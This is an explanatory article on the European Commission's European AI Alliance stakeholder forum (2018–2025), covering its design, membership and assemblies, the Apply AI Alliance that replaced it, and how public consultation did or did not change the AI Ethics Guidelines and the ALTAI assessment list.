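# The European AI Alliance: the European Commission's stakeholder forum on AI policy

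## What the European AI Alliance was and how it worked

The European AI Alliance was an online forum on artificial intelligence policy. The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, opened it in June 2018 and replaced it in October 2025. Anyone with an interest in AI could join and post opinions, papers and events on Futurium, the Commission's website for policy discussion. The Commission also held a large public assembly every year or two. Over the same period, the EU wrote its first general law on AI, the AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. On its web page *The European AI Alliance*, the Commission credits members with a part in "some of the most important policy initiatives" on AI. Whether they deserve that credit depends partly on the forum's design, which determined what members could do and who had a duty to read their posts.

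### From promise to launch

In April 2018, the European Commission set out its AI strategy in *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a Communication (a policy paper without legal force) that promised to set up the Alliance by July. The paper describes the Alliance in two different ways. The part on ethics and law describes a framework in which stakeholders and experts would draft AI ethics guidelines by the end of the year. The part on cooperation describes a much broader platform where businesses, consumer organisations, trade unions and other civil society bodies would work on "all aspects of AI", share good practice and encourage private investment. One stated aim was to agree on measures to encourage the development and use of AI, so uptake, the main focus of the forum's successor, was a concern from the start.

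The European Commission announced the European AI Alliance on 9 March 2018 in *Call for a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which also invited applications for a group of experts to steer the forum. According to the Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), it named 52 experts to the group and opened the forum's online platform on 14 June 2018.

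### The Expert Group and its two roles

The 52 formed the High-Level Expert Group on AI (the Expert Group). The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* lists three tasks for the group. It had to advise the Commission on the medium- and long-term challenges of AI, in recommendations that would feed into policy and the evaluation of existing laws, and it had to propose ethics guidelines. It also had to help the Commission reach a broader public through the Alliance and collect that public's views on the group's work and the Commission's own. In a footnote, the Commission stated that nothing the group delivered would bind it to any particular follow-up.

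The Commission had planned for up to 30 members, but it received nearly 500 applications and appointed 52 people. The call was open to individuals acting in a personal capacity, individuals representing an interest shared by several stakeholders, and organisations that sent a representative. Members received no fee. By one member's count in March 2019, 23 came from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society.

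The group also acted as the Alliance's steering group. Its members wrote the drafts, put them to the forum for comment and decided what to do with the comments. At the group's first meeting, on 27 June 2018, a Commission official listed engagement with the Alliance as one of three deliverables, along with the ethics guidelines and a policy and investment strategy. According to the European Commission's *Minutes of the High Level Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the members then split into two working groups, one for the guidelines and one for the strategy, with none for the Alliance. The Commission planned three workshops with the wider community and strongly encouraged the experts to write blog posts for the platform, which already had about a thousand members.

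The 2018 documents (the March notice, the call for applications and the platform's own guide) describe the Expert Group as steering the Alliance. Later accounts reverse this. On its web page, in a version saved in April 2025, the European Commission wrote that it had created the Alliance "to steer the work" of the Expert Group. *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023) repeats that the Alliance "literally steered" the group and cites the same page. The 2018 documents are better evidence because they date from the months when the Commission was setting up both bodies, and the call contains the rules under which the group worked. The difference matters a lot for judging the Alliance's influence. Its members could raise any topic among themselves, but the Expert Group and the Commission decided what to draft and when to ask for comments.

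### Joining and posting

Futurium grew out of Digital Futures, a foresight project that the Commission's digital department ran from 2011 to 2013. The department kept the site afterwards and used it to test ways of involving outsiders in policymaking. The site consists of groups, one of which was the Alliance. Under the site's present rules, each new group needs the backing of a Commission unit or another official Commission body. The European Commission explains on Futurium's information page that anyone can read a public group, but only registered users can write in it.

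Rugani sets out how a newcomer joined in 2023. The first step was an EU Login account, the single username and password for the Commission's web services. The second was a membership form. It asked for the applicant's country, whether the applicant was joining in a personal capacity or for an organisation, and which interest the applicant wished to represent. Two further questions, on the reasons for joining and on the applicant's Twitter account, were optional. For the interest, the form offered twelve choices:

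- government, or a public international organisation
- industry, consultancy, or a financial institution
- a professional association or a trade union
- a consumer organisation or another NGO
- academia or a think tank
- an organisation representing churches and religious communities

The question was compulsory, and its twelve possible answers did not include "citizen". People who joined out of private interest still had to pick one, so any breakdown of the membership by interest may be unreliable. An administrator then approved the request, usually within a few hours, according to Rugani. People who were not EU citizens could probably join too, since the European Commission's current *FAQ* for Futurium states that the site is open to them.

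Members had access to several sections of the forum. The European Commission described them in a guide for new members, written while the Expert Group was still preparing its draft guidelines.

| Section | Content | Who could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Blog | News of the Commission's AI work; questions and drafts put out for comment | The Commission and the Expert Group; members sent feedback |
| Forum | Open-ended discussion of AI topics | Any member |
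| Documents | Official papers from the Commission, governments and international organisations | The guide gives members no role |
| Open library | Reports, papers and links | Any member |
| Events | Conferences, webinars and meetings, including closed meetings of the Expert Group | Members too, with moderators checking relevance |

Two more pages listed the 52 experts and everybody who had joined the Alliance.

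The blog had the most direct connection to policy, because the Expert Group and the Commission asked their questions there. At first, members could not choose its topics. By 2023 the Commission had opened it to members' own articles, though Rugani notes that an editorial team had to validate each one. The Commission had also added a section for examples of good practice, "Trustworthy AI in practice".

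### What the Commission promised in return

The Commission's promises about members' input varied from one document to the next. In the call for applications, it required the Expert Group to reflect the input it received "in a faithful and balanced manner". At the launch in June, the Commission went further and announced that the Alliance's input "will be included" in the group's recommendations. In the guide for members, it wrote more cautiously that the experts would use members' feedback in preparing their drafts and that the Commission would consider it in making policy. Outsiders would find it very hard to check whether the Commission had considered a comment.

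Alliance members had no vote. Under the call, the Expert Group adopted its texts by consensus or, if it came to a vote, by a simple majority of its own members. Even the official observers at its meetings could not vote. The guide from the Alliance's early years gives members no right to a reply, or to an explanation when the experts or the Commission set a suggestion aside. Futurium's present rules contain no such right either. The European Commission's *Use Policy* covers what users may post and allows moderators to remove offending posts without notice. On the effect of users' contributions, the European Commission's *Participating in Groups* says only that they "can influence" policy debates. Both texts apply to the whole site and seem to be newer than the Alliance's early years, so they do not show which rules applied in 2018.

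Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU institutions to let citizens and associations make their views known and to maintain a regular dialogue with civil society. It also requires the Commission to consult the parties concerned. Rugani counts the Alliance among the EU's tools for this kind of online participation and calls it the best example in the field of AI. The treaty provisions Rugani quotes do not entitle individual participants to an answer.

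### After the Expert Group

In July 2020 the Expert Group delivered its last major product for developers, a self-assessment questionnaire called the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). The group's mandate then ended, but the forum continued. *Engage with the European AI Alliance*, from the AI-on-Demand Platform, a website for AI resources that grew out of the Commission's 2018 strategy, describes how the forum began as a source of feedback for the experts and became a general meeting place for discussing AI policy. On its web page, the European Commission also gave members the more practical job of sharing good practice and helping developers use ALTAI.

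The change meant that members lost a body whose written duties, until 2020, included gathering their views and reflecting them in its reports. Neither page mentions this loss, and the Commission's later description of the forum includes no successor. Members still had the Commission's undertaking to consider what people wrote, and any formal consultations it chose to run.

Rugani proposed in 2023 that the Alliance become a permanent channel for dialogue on AI policy. After the AI Act was adopted, it could, for example, help work out which AI systems the EU should prohibit and which it should regulate tightly. The Commission eventually chose a forum with a different focus.

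### The Apply AI Alliance

The Commission created the Apply AI Alliance on 8 October 2025 as part of its *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), a plan to spread the use of AI in the public sector and in ten groups of industries, from healthcare and robotics to defence and the media. The main reason for the plan was slow uptake. Only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI, and 12.6% of small and medium-sized ones, which the Commission regarded as a threat to competitiveness and to Europe's technological independence. It set aside around €1 billion from existing programmes for the plan. It gave a narrower reason for creating the forum. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches the Apply AI Alliance to shape European AI policies*, the forum would bring together AI providers, industry leaders, academia and the public sector so that policy rests on "real-world needs". That list omits civil society,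 although civil society organisations may take part.

Much of the old forum survived. The new one is also on Futurium, and individuals as well as organisations from any country may join. A single posting area, the Community Exchange Platform, does the work of the former blog and forum. Users sort their posts with tags for the type of post and the topic, as the European Commission explains in *Welcome to the Community Exchange Platform!*

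The larger novelty is a second tier, in which the Commission's departments hold yearly workshops on AI in their own sectors. The results go to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, which uses them to work out possible policy measures and presents these at an annual gathering. This route from input to policy is more definite than any the Commission set out for the old Alliance after 2020, but it is open to fewer people. The Commission asks those who want to attend the workshops or the gathering to sign up to its *Stakeholders' Catalogue*, which it describes as its "phonebook", and warns that signing up does not guarantee an invitation. It admits only organisations with headquarters in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Companies, universities, trade unions, charities and religious communities all qualify. Private citizens and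 companies with headquarters in the United States cannot join the catalogue, though they can post on the open platform.

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who was a member of the Expert Group that steered the old forum, has criticised the strategy behind the new one. She objects to its "AI first policy", under which the Commission encourages organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. In *Apply AI*, a blog post of 3 October, Dignum (2026) calls this the wrong starting point and argues that an organisation should first ask what it wants to achieve, for whom, and whether AI is a suitable means. She grants that the strategy tells organisations to weigh benefits and risks, but objects that considering AI by default leaves the burden of proof with those who doubt that it is needed. In her view, a legal order founded on European values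 should put that burden on whoever deploys the system.

Dignum supports this with two scandals, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which governments automated decisions about welfare payments and wrongly demanded money from large numbers of people. Both are strong warnings about public administration, but they are less relevant to a factory that uses AI to predict when a machine will fail. Both also happened before the strategy existed, so they cannot show what "AI first" has done in practice. The Commission starts from the share of firms that use AI, while Dignum would judge progress by wellbeing and rights, and on that view a low rate of use is not in itself a problem. The post discusses the strategy but not the design of either forum.

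Dignum's post was prompted by the Apply AI Summit. She complained that the draft agenda gave the AI Act, the workforce and safety one parallel session each. The Commission scheduled the summit for 17 November 2026, in Brussels and online. Its event page, *Apply AI Summit*, listed 900 planned participants. The day before the summit, the Commission's *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe's AI innovation and uptake* put the number at nearly 1,000 in person, with room for another 2,500 online. Both sources predate the event, so these figures are forecasts rather than attendance counts.

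## Who joined and who came to the assemblies

About a thousand people joined the Alliance within two weeks of its launch, and 2,656 were registered on 4 February 2019, according to Rugani. By October 2020 it had more than 4,000 members, according to the European Commission's event page for that month's assembly, *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020). Growth had therefore slowed from more than 200 new members a month to fewer than 100, unless the true total in 2020 was far above 4,000. An undated description on AI4Europe, the website of the AI-on-Demand Platform, still gave the figure as over 4,000 sometime after that assembly. It is unclear how many members the forum had when the Commission closed it in 2025.

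These totals count people who completed the registration form. Neither is broken down by country or interest, so they do not show whether most members were lobbyists, researchers or private citizens. They also do not show how many members ever wrote anything, because a consultant who joined to follow the news counts the same as an organisation that commented on every draft.

### Activity on the forum

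AI4Europe says members contribute to "a daily exchange of views". The forum looks less active than that in its surviving pages, but these are few and none gives the number of active posters.

The European Commission's invitation, *Join the first European AI Alliance Assembly* (2019), drew 22 comments in two weeks of May 2019. The organiser wrote eight of them. Six came from members whose accounts still exist, and most of those are a single line, such as "Looking forward to it!" The other eight came from accounts that no longer exist, and their text is gone. Judging by the organiser's replies, one of the missing comments suggested a place for arts and culture in the programme and another apparently raised skills and talent, so the surviving thread makes members look less thoughtful than they were.

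The organiser liked the suggestion about the arts but did not add a session. She replied that the agenda was more or less settled and followed the topics members had discussed most over the past year. If so, forum discussion shaped the conference programme.

After the second assembly, the Commission posted its report on the forum and asked members what the third should focus on. A saved copy of that post, the European Commission's *2nd European AI Alliance Assembly*, shows no replies. Members also started their own discussions, two of which appear in previews on the Commission's site. In one, a member doubts that new AI technologies are useful yet and calls for experts "with their own voice". In the other, a member proposes that the EU run a "store platform" for testing and certification. Both posts give opinions on AI in general and have no obvious link to a text the Commission was drafting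 at the time.

Tags on the European Commission's *Apply AI Alliance* pages, the successor forum, give a rough idea of how much was posted. The tag "study" appears on 185 posts, "blog" on 132 and "discussion" on 27. These counts seem to include both old and new posts, and one post can have several tags, so they cannot be added up or attributed to the old Alliance alone. If most posts have a tag, the archive holds hundreds of posts rather than many thousands, which would fit a forum where most members read and few wrote.

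### The assemblies

The European Commission counts four assemblies. On its web page about the Alliance, it gives average attendance at its events as 500 people in person and 1,000 online.

| Assembly | Format | Reported audience |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels, 26 June 2019 | In person, with plenary sessions streamed | Around 500, going by the Commission's average for in-person events |
| 9 October 2020 | Online | Over 1,400 live viewers; 1,900 views |
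| Slovenia, 14–15 September 2021 | Conference with the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the EU | About 2,000 |
| Madrid, 16–17 November 2023 | In person and online | No figure in the Spanish government's account |

Anyone could register for the Brussels assembly, but Alliance members and organisations interested in testing the Ethics Guidelines had priority. The Expert Group presented its policy and investment recommendations and launched the trial of the assessment list that became ALTAI. Four break-out sessions followed, which the Commission said would inform future policy.

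Two organisations published accounts of the day. FERMA (2019), the federation of European risk managers' associations, reported that Mariya Gabriel, the Commissioner for the digital economy, had proposed investing €20 billion a year in AI, and that the Commission meant to regulate cautiously, sector by sector. It highlighted a risk-based and proportionate regulatory framework from among the Expert Group's 33 recommendations. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation that had belonged to the Alliance since June 2018, welcomed the Expert Group's work but wanted legislation without delay to protect people's rights and freedoms.

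Less than two years later, the Commission proposed a general law on AI. Homo Digitalis had registered, attended and asked for legislation, but this does not establish that its request had any effect. By October 2020, the European Parliament had produced a report on rules for AI, and EU leaders had asked the Commission to define high-risk AI. These actions are at least as likely to have influenced the Commission as a request from a member of its forum.

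### The second assembly in detail

The October 2020 assembly was the best placed of the four to affect the AI Act, because it took place after the White Paper consultation had closed in June and six months before the proposal. Margrethe Vestager, then an Executive Vice-President of the Commission, called the event an opportunity to deepen the debate before the proposal, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial Intelligence*, published that day.

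The Commission published two attendance figures for the second assembly. Its event report, *Second European AI Alliance Assembly* (2020), gives 1,900 online participants from 52 countries, including all 27 member states. Its event page gives over 1,400 participants who followed the sessions live and 1,900 total views on the day. The lower figure is the better estimate of the audience, because someone who watched a plenary session and then opened a workshop may have produced two views.

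Two plenary sessions and seven workshops had 43 listed panellists in total, not counting moderators. Twelve worked for companies, including Amazon, IBM, Bosch and a Dutch start-up. Many of the others were academics, and the rest included officials, standards specialists and a member of the European Parliament. Only Ursula Pachl of the consumer federation BEUC and Ella Jakubowska of European Digital Rights (EDRi) represented consumer or digital rights organisations. The event report identifies panellists by employer or institution, so it does not show how many belonged to the Alliance.

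Viewers could send questions to the panels and vote in online polls. Some polls produced only a list of common words. Asked about the difficulties of buying AI for the public sector, for instance, viewers mostly mentioned transparency, trust, liability and a lack of skills. The two polls on regulation were more pointed:

- Should regulation be limited to high-risk AI systems? Most voters said no.
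- Is a system that sorts job applications and recommends whom to interview a high-risk system? Most said yes.

The answer to the first question went against the White Paper, in which the Commission had aimed its mandatory requirements at high-risk systems. The event report gives neither the number of votes nor the size of the majority. On the second question, voters agreed with speakers at the event. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor at the University of Vienna, argued that personnel management should always count as high-risk, and the Parliament's report treated employment the same way.

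The workshop on biometric identification, such as facial recognition, ended without agreement. Javier Rodríguez Saeta, head of the facial recognition company Herta Security, listed uses in policing and border control and supported regulation along the lines of the White Paper. Christoph Busch, who teaches biometrics, opposed any prohibition and summed up his position as "Test not ban." Jakubowska wanted some uses prohibited. She argued that existing data protection law had failed to prevent widespread abuse and that surveillance discouraged people from joining lawful protests. David Reichel of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights said there was a lack of knowledge and asked for an evidence-based approach.

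A viewer asked how anyone could validly consent to biometric identification in a public space. Busch answered that it required explicit consent or another legal basis, while Jakubowska said it could not be lawful. The "Main outcomes" section of the event report has one line for each panellist, so an official could have cited the workshop for or against a ban.

The workshop on high-risk systems dealt with conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a product meets legal requirements, and its recorded outcomes are again individual views. Kathrin Watson of Bosch accepted self-assessment for simple, low-risk uses but thought an independent assessor should check high-risk systems. She also preferred one general AI law to separate laws for each sector, which she expected to leave gaps. Clara Neppel of IEEE, an engineering association that writes standards, also favoured general rules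 that each sector could adapt. She advised the Commission to concentrate on public services first, since people cannot choose another provider. Patrick Bezombes, who coordinated AI standards work at the French standards body AFNOR, warned that a standard on an immature topic such as explainability could take five to eight years.

Other sessions came closer to a common position. The panel on liability saw a strong case for revising the EU's directive on defective products and supported strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, for high-risk AI. Speakers in different sessions, including Wendehorst, Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS and Francesca Rossi of IBM, objected to defining high risk by sector. Amazon's Eirini Zafeiratou thought that how a system is used mattered more. This objection was probably the clearest message the Commission could have taken from the day, though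 it came from invited speakers, who had other ways of reaching the Commission.

The workshop on the public sector was the only session in which a Commission official named the policy that would use the results. Its moderator, Anne-Marie Sassen, said the conclusions would help the Commission develop its "adopt AI" programme, a plan from the White Paper to support public purchases of AI.

### After the proposal

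The third assembly, held in September 2021 as a "High-Level Conference on AI", had the largest reported audience. Rugani reports about 2,000 participants and over 80 speakers. In an announcement carried by the European Internet Forum, the organisers presented the conference as a follow-up to the AI Act proposal and the updated Coordinated Plan, the Commission's plan for joint work on AI with national governments. Both had appeared in April, so the assembly came too late to influence the proposal, though Parliament and the national governments could still amend it.

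In 2022 the Commission involved the Alliance in two events, one in March at the world fair in Dubai and one in June on a Spanish scheme for testing AI under a regulator's supervision. It did not count either among the numbered assemblies.

The fourth assembly was held as planned at the Casa de América in Madrid. *The 4th AI Alliance Assembly* (2023), a notice published five days later by LivAI, an EU-funded education project, confirms the dates and venue. It was the first assembly since 2019 that people could attend either in person or online. Seats were limited and visitors needed security clearance. The organisers allocated places in order of application while trying to ensure that most stakeholders had at least one representative attending in person, according to the European Commission's *4th European AI Alliance Assembly* (2023).

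By then the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were in the last stage of negotiating the AI Act. Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary for AI, discussed the Act on a panel with Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, two members of the European Parliament. Another session covered harm and discrimination from generative AI, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) announced a speaker for it.

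The assembly's most tangible result was a declaration in which seven Latin American and Caribbean countries and five EU members promised to cooperate on AI policy. They agreed it in a closed session alongside the public programme, according to the Spanish government's *Spain promotes cooperation and regulatory convergence on AI between Europe, Latin America* (La Moncloa, 2023). The Government of Slovenia (2023) wrote that it and Spain had been working with the region on an AI initiative since a meeting in December 2022. The declaration was therefore mainly the work of governments, which used the assembly as an occasion to sign it.

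It is unclear whether a fifth assembly followed. An April 2025 copy of the Commission's list of events ends with Madrid, but it still describes Madrid as a future event, so the Commission may not have added later ones.

### Did size dilute the forum's impact?

If anyone can join a forum, it may grow until each contribution matters little. The 52 unpaid experts had limited time to read comments. The surviving threads are too few to show how the number of posts, and the share answered, changed as membership grew, and they concern events rather than policy drafts. They show no sign of overload, however. In May 2019 the organiser was still answering people individually, and the later request for ideas seems to have received no replies, so low participation may have been a bigger problem than overload.

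Size mattered more at the assemblies. The 2020 event had more than 1,400 live viewers, and the report on it lists 18 individual audience questions. Even if the report omits many, most viewers cannot have had an exchange with a panellist. Everybody could vote in polls, but the organisers wrote the questions and voters could not explain their answers. Jakubowska was on a panel, so she could argue for a ban in front of the Commission official who moderated it. That opportunity depended on an invitation and would have been the same in a forum of any size.

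## What changed in the Ethics Guidelines and the assessment list after consultation

Comparing the draft and final versions of the Ethics Guidelines tests the Alliance's influence more closely than attendance figures do. The Expert Group published the draft on 18 December 2018 and the final version on 8 April 2019, with a public consultation in between. Changes between those dates could have come from the public, from the group's own members or from the member states, whose representatives met the group on 22 January 2019. Anything the group cut before publishing the draft cannot be a result of the consultation.

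### The consultation

The Commission collected comments through a web form that followed the draft section by section. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholder Consultation on Draft AI Ethics Guidelines* (2018), the original deadline of 18 January 2019 was extended to 1 February after many requests. A Commission official explained on the forum that the earlier date would let the group discuss the input with the member states on 22 January. Comments that arrived in the last ten days came too late for that meeting.

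The form brought in 506 contributions, which Rugani counts as the Alliance's work. But non-members could use the form too, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), so fewer than 506 came from Alliance members, possibly far fewer. Little of the debate took place on the forum itself, at least under the Commission's announcement. One member congratulated the experts there, another said they had looked for weak points in the draft, and the official thanked both for using the form.

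Nathalie Smuha coordinated the Expert Group for the Commission, so she knew the process first-hand but also had some reason to present it favourably. She writes that the member states gave the group feedback in January but does not say what they asked for, so their influence on the changes described below is unknown.

The experts had little time to deal with so many comments. A timetable in slides by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), a member of the group, shows a meeting on 14 February, 13 days after the deadline. By then the group was to have a revised draft, and it hoped to agree in principle on the first two of the three chapters. It planned to finish the whole document on 18 and 19 March.

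On 8 April, the group published the final text along with a summary of the main criticisms and what it had done about them. The guide for Alliance members had not promised such a reply. The Commission also published the comments of respondents who agreed to this.

### What respondents asked for

ETNO, the association of Europe's telecoms operators, liked the draft's vision of "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" and saw a possible competitive advantage in it. It stressed that robust EU rules already applied to AI, and wanted the final text to fit them and include "strong proportionality and risk-based principles".

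The Protestant Church in Germany (EKD) thought the same draft was too friendly to business. In its *Stakeholders Consultation on draft AI Ethics Guidelines*, the EKD objected that the experts had given concrete examples of AI's opportunities but were vague about its risks.

Researchers mostly offered expertise. CLAIRE, a European network for AI research, asked nine specialists in ethical, legal and social questions to analyse the draft and submitted their response through the Alliance platform. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge answered the group's request for further methods of making AI trustworthy. Its *Response to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposes, among other things, learning from the cybersecurity community and exploring different models of openness.

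Some respondents could also comment through the dialogue with religious and non-confessional organisations that the EU treaties provide for. The European Commission (2019) held a meeting about the draft as part of this dialogue on 9 January. Five bodies, including the EKD and the European Humanist Federation, then sent written comments to a unit in the Commission's justice department. An official's overview, the European Commission's *Comments from members of the Art.17 Dialogue on the Ethics Guidelines*, records that three of them criticised the timing and length of the consultation, which had begun a week before Christmas. Any influence the churches had on the Guidelines may have come through this dialogue.

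Commenters disagreed about the draft's tone. According to Smuha, some found it too negative about AI and others too optimistic, and the group could hardly satisfy both. Comments had more effect where they agreed, and Smuha connects several changes with them:

- Respondents wanted guidance for cases in which two ethical principles pull in different directions. The group added a section on trade-offs.
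- They considered "made in Europe" too narrow an aim, although ETNO had praised it. The final framework covers AI used in Europe, wherever its makers are.
- They complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law, which might encourage "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to avoid binding rules. A small legal task force went through the text to remove the confusion.

The third change is the best documented. In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components: an ethical purpose, which included respect for the law, and technical robustness. In the final version it has three, because the group separated "lawful" from "ethical". Smuha names the complaint, the people who dealt with it and the new wording, which is strong evidence that the consultation changed the text.

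Even so, the change gave developers no legal help. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* notes that the Guidelines contain no guidance on the "lawful" component. Respondents who objected to voluntary guidelines in principle could not succeed either, because the Commission had asked the group for a non-binding text.

### Principles and requirements before and after

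The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) by the Expert Group (AI HLEG) contains five ethical principles and ten requirements for AI systems. The final version has four principles and seven requirements. The table matches the principles and requirements in the two versions by content.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final version, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Beneficence ("do good") | No equivalent principle |
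| | Non-maleficence ("do no harm") | Prevention of harm |
| | Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy |
| | Justice | Fairness |
| | Explicability | Explicability |
| Requirements | Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| | Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
| | Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
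| | Transparency | Transparency |
| | Non-discrimination; design for all | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| | Accountability | Accountability |
| | No equivalent requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |

Most of the shortening came from merging. Six of the final seven requirements cover the original ten, so only one requirement is new, and only one principle was actually removed.

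### Well-being added, "do good" removed

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) includes a new requirement on societal and environmental well-being, which Rugani lists among the results of the consultation. Under this requirement, AI systems should benefit everyone, "including future generations", and their makers should consider the environment and other living beings. Rugani also cites Andrea Renda of CEPS, who thinks consultation through the Alliance made the experts more ambitious and broadened their approach. The new requirement and the wider geographical scope both support Renda's view.

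The idea was already present in the AI HLEG draft, which extended the principle of avoiding harm to animals and the environment. A footnote also mentioned the computing power that AI consumes and the mining of minerals for batteries. The consultation is a plausible reason the experts turned this material into a separate requirement, but the evidence is much weaker than for the separation of law and ethics. Rugani quotes no comment that asked for the requirement, and Smuha does not include it among the changes she connects with comments.

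The removal of the "do good" principle may partly explain the new requirement in the final text. The draft's five principles came from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who was also a member of the Expert Group. Four of them go back to medical ethics, where a duty to do good is easy to understand because a doctor has a patient to help. The experts had placed sustainability, environmental protection and the protection of democracy under "do good". All three appear under the new requirement, perhaps because the group needed somewhere else to put them after dropping the principle.

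According to Rugani, the principle of doing good was dropped because it could not be a moral imperative in every case, for example in fundamental research, and because it seemed a poor fit for AI. The final text still includes improving individual and collective well-being as a goal of trustworthy AI. This is a weaker demand, since a developer can share a goal without having a duty to advance it in each project.

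Rugani again credits the consultation, but Smuha names beneficence as one of the most controversial points within the group. She adds that the experts often did not divide on such points by industry, academia and civil society. The principle was therefore at risk regardless of public opinion. Comments may have been decisive, but there is stronger evidence that the members' own disagreement was the cause.

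### The "red lines"

The best-known dispute over the Guidelines concerns uses of AI that the experts might have ruled out altogether. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta that the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch published in English, gives Metzinger's account of how the dispute began. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

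According to Klöver and Fanta, industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, another member, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure it was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

The article gives no date for the removal of the term, but other documents narrow it down. The European Commission's slides for the group's October 2018 meeting in Helsinki list a session called "Red Lines" under Metzinger's and Bergmann's first names. The agenda for 8 November, the European Commission's *AI HLEG Meeting* (2018), still lists a subgroup with that name. In the draft published on 18 December, the matching section is titled "Critical concerns raised by AI", and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the chapters on principles and requirements. The experts most likely dropped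 the wording between the November meeting and the draft's publication, before the public had seen any text.

Neither the consultation nor the member states' meeting in January can have caused that deletion, and the subgroup had not finished its work when the member states met the Expert Group in Helsinki in October. The remaining explanation is that the Expert Group's own members were responsible, as Metzinger and Pachl maintain. Both had lost the argument, so their account of who was responsible needs some caution, but it is consistent with the dates.

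Smuha partly defends the process. The group adopted the Guidelines by consensus, so no one set of stakeholders could impose its views. Any member could also have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, and none did. But consensus makes it easier to keep something out than to put it in, so companies did not need a majority to remove "red lines" if they could hold up agreement until the others gave way.

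The draft kept the subjects on Metzinger's list as concerns, with softer wording. For instance, mass scoring of citizens by public authorities "endangers" European values, "especially" when it is disproportionate or conflicts with fundamental rights. Elsewhere the AI HLEG was much firmer: "Citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government." The experts told respondents that they had not agreed on how serious these concerns were and asked for specific comments. Respondents could therefore ask for firm prohibitions, but the term did not return. The final version puts the concerns in a closing section, together with examples of AI's benefits.

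The section on trade-offs, which the group added after the consultation, treats some rights and principles, such as human dignity, as "absolute". Under that section, nobody should develop or use a system in a form for which no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger acknowledged in his March slides that such situations could occur. His complaint to Klöver and Fanta that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable ethical principles is therefore slightly too strong. However, the final text has no list of forbidden uses, so each developer has to decide whether a particular system is ethically unacceptable.

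### Long-term risks

The treatment of long-term risks changed after the consultation began. The draft has a subsection on dangers that the experts considered speculative and perhaps very unlikely, but potentially very harmful. Its three examples are machines with conscious experience, machines that form moral judgements and act on them, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI means a system that could learn any intellectual task a human can. The experts said the subsection was "highly controversial" among them and asked for the public's views.

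Smuha calls the subsection on long-term risks the clearest case of conflicting comments in the consultation and writes that respondents were divided in the same way as the experts. The group argued about it until the last hour of its last meeting before adopting the Guidelines. Most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they could not agree on whether these included AGI or artificial moral agents. They eventually removed the subsection and left a footnote, quoted by Klöver and Fanta, which says that some members take such risks seriously and that "many others consider this unrealistic".

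Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, both academics, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in, so industry pressure does not explain this cut very well. Smuha likewise remarks that opinion on AGI often did not divide by stakeholder group. The cut also qualifies Renda's claim about greater ambition, because the group narrowed its text after consulting the public.

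Haggstrom (2019), an outside commenter, describes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* commenting on the draft in January and then working with Metzinger on passages for the final version. The group used none of these passages, and both men were disappointed with the result. Metzinger wrote that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed, though he still thought the Guidelines were the best in the world on their subject.

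### The pilot of the assessment list

The third chapter of the Guidelines is the assessment list that became ALTAI. One of its questions is whether a developer has assessed the forms of attack to which a system could be vulnerable. In the draft, the experts promised to show how the list would work in several specific uses of AI, but the final version did not include these case studies. According to Smuha, the experts had planned to test the list in practice before releasing the final document but ran out of time. They therefore published the list as a trial version and proposed that the Commission organise a pilot, which gave them until 2020 to improve it.

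The pilot ran from 26 June, the day of the first Alliance assembly, to 1 December 2019. According to *Is your AI trustworthy?*, a note by the law firm Reed Smith, more than 450 stakeholders had registered a few days before it closed. The European Commission says more than 350 took part. If both figures count the same kind of participant, most of those who registered contributed.

They could give feedback in three ways:

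- Registered participants filled in an online survey. DataEthics.eu's *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* mentions two questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical stakeholders.
- Selected organisations gave in-depth interviews, fifty in all according to DataEthics.eu.
- Anyone could post examples of good practice on the Alliance.

Only the third route used the forum. The Commission gives no separate figure for that route, so the 350 participants may include very few who posted on the forum. Interviews and questionnaires also seem better suited to finding out which questions confused people, since the experts could ask about the list directly.

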